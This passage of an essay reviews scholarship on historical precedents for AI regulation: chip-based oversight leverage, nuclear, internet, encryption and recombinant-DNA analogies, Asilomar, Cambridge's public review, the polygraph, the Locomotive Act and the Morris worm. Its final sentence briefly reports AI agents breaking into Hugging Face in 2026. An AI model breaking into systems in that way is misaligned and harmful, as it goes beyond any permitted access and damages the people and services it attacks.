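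Belfield would instead use chips as leverage. Governments would let companies acquire the huge numbers of chips needed for frontier training only if they accepted oversight. A company can pay a fine and carry on, but it cannot train a frontier model without the hardware. This leverage weakens as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

### Which precedent?

Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He asks how dangerous each is, whether it has both military and civilian uses, how much it costs to compete, and whether officials can control some physical part of it.

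If advanced AI proves dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, he thinks parts of the nuclear regime could suit it. If it poses little risk, private standard-setting like the internet's would be enough. For AI that is dangerous but cheap to build, he looks to genetic engineering, where trusted scientific bodies helped researchers agree on norms. He warns against copying US encryption policy, which relied on export controls and failed to stop the software spreading.

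Vermeer's scheme is useful because it ties each precedent to facts that officials can check, but those facts change. A model that is very expensive to train resembles his nuclear case. If the same ability becomes cheap within a few years, it moves into the group where hardware controls no longer work, and officials may have spent those years building a nuclear-style agency.

He also classes recombinant DNA as having no military use, which makes the success of the 1974 pause seem easier to explain than it is. The question at Asilomar was narrow and technical partly because the organisers had left weapons off the agenda.

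Vermeer stresses the agreement among researchers in this episode, while Aidinoff and Kaiser give much of the credit to Cambridge and other towns that argued over the rules in public. They conclude that self-policing is never enough, that oversight must include people outside research, and that reviews must be repeated. Cambridge's experience supports their claim that lay people can oversee research competently. It is weaker evidence that lay people will write different rules, since the review board there accepted NIH's guidelines with some additions.

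*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that AI is software rather than uranium, that private companies lead the field, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger.

Hatz finds that the comparison can be useful despite these differences. It gives scholars a vocabulary, as when they adapt the theory of nuclear deterrence to rival AI projects. They can also learn from failures, such as the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union saw as a way to lock in American dominance. And the comparison makes bold proposals respectable, because serious people once proposed that governments give up control of the bomb. These are good reasons to read nuclear history, but they don't show that a particular nuclear policy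 would work for AI.

Some of the newest works in Hatz's review borrow from reactor safety and would require developers to show that risks stay below limits set in advance. Reactor regulators did not state how much risk was acceptable until 1986, nearly 40 years after Teller's committee first met, and they still do not require applicants to prove that they meet the figure.

### Can regulators learn from cases at all?

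People who argue from history usually choose famous cases such as Asilomar, which is famous partly because it was dramatic and ended in agreement. Few cite the polygraph. Aidinoff and Kaiser recount that an American court rejected lie-detector evidence in the early 1920s because scientists did not generally accept the method. Courts went on resisting it, but nobody regulated its use elsewhere. By 1983 employers and others outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year, mostly to job applicants. A collection of cases in which someone worked out what regulators should ask leaves out technologies like the polygraph, so it makes success look more common than it is.

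Hatz reports similar doubts among the scholars who use nuclear history. Each event happened only once, nobody can know what a different decision would have led to, and the surviving records may be biased.

Comparing places that faced the same technology gives a partial answer. Britain and the United States wrote very different rules for embryo research, as Europe and the United States did for GM crops. These comparisons show that the technology alone did not determine the rules, but they do not prove what caused the differences.

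Causes are harder to identify within a single case. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour on open roads and two in towns, and required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. MPs were thinking of steam engines that weighed 12 to 14 tons, but the act also covered the one-ton motor cars that came later. Parliament raised the limit to 14 miles an hour in 1896. People still say Britain lost its lead in cars because of the act. Lindsey repeats the claim without trying to prove it. The German engineers Benz and Daimler introduced the public to petrol engines in the 1880s, so Britain might have fallen behind anyway.

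Aidinoff and Kaiser's account of Cambridge has the same difficulty. They point out that the city became a centre of biotechnology after passing its ordinance, and they treat public participation as essential to that success. But Harvard and MIT were already there, and companies might have come without the ordinance.

Historians can reduce this problem by tracing how a rule produced its effect. Bommasani and colleagues concentrated on moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, and used documents from the time. The steamboat evidence meets that standard fairly well. The 1838 act did not define "suitable", and 14 years later a licensed boat had two lifeboats for 500 people.

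Analogies can also persuade people more than the evidence justifies. Someone who wants international inspectors can cite the nuclear regime, and someone who wants open models can cite the internet. Vermeer quotes the scholar Matthijs Maas, who wrote that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". Accounts of the history can also get details wrong. Aidinoff and Kaiser write that the scientists at Asilomar recommended extending the moratorium, but the participants voted to end it and kept only a few kinds of experiment off limits.

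Regulators should take questions from history and look for the answers in evidence about AI. The case of the *Henry Clay* is a good reason to ask who chose the auditor and whether the auditor's standard includes a number, but it can't show whether a model is safe.

Officials would not escape precedents by refusing to use them, either. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the internet and infected 5 to 10 per cent of the connected machines within a day. Bommasani and colleagues describe how prosecutors used a 1986 computer-fraud law against Morris, who became the first person convicted under it. He received probation, a fine and community service, but the weaknesses he had exploited remained. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the Federal Trade Commission turned to consumer protection law.
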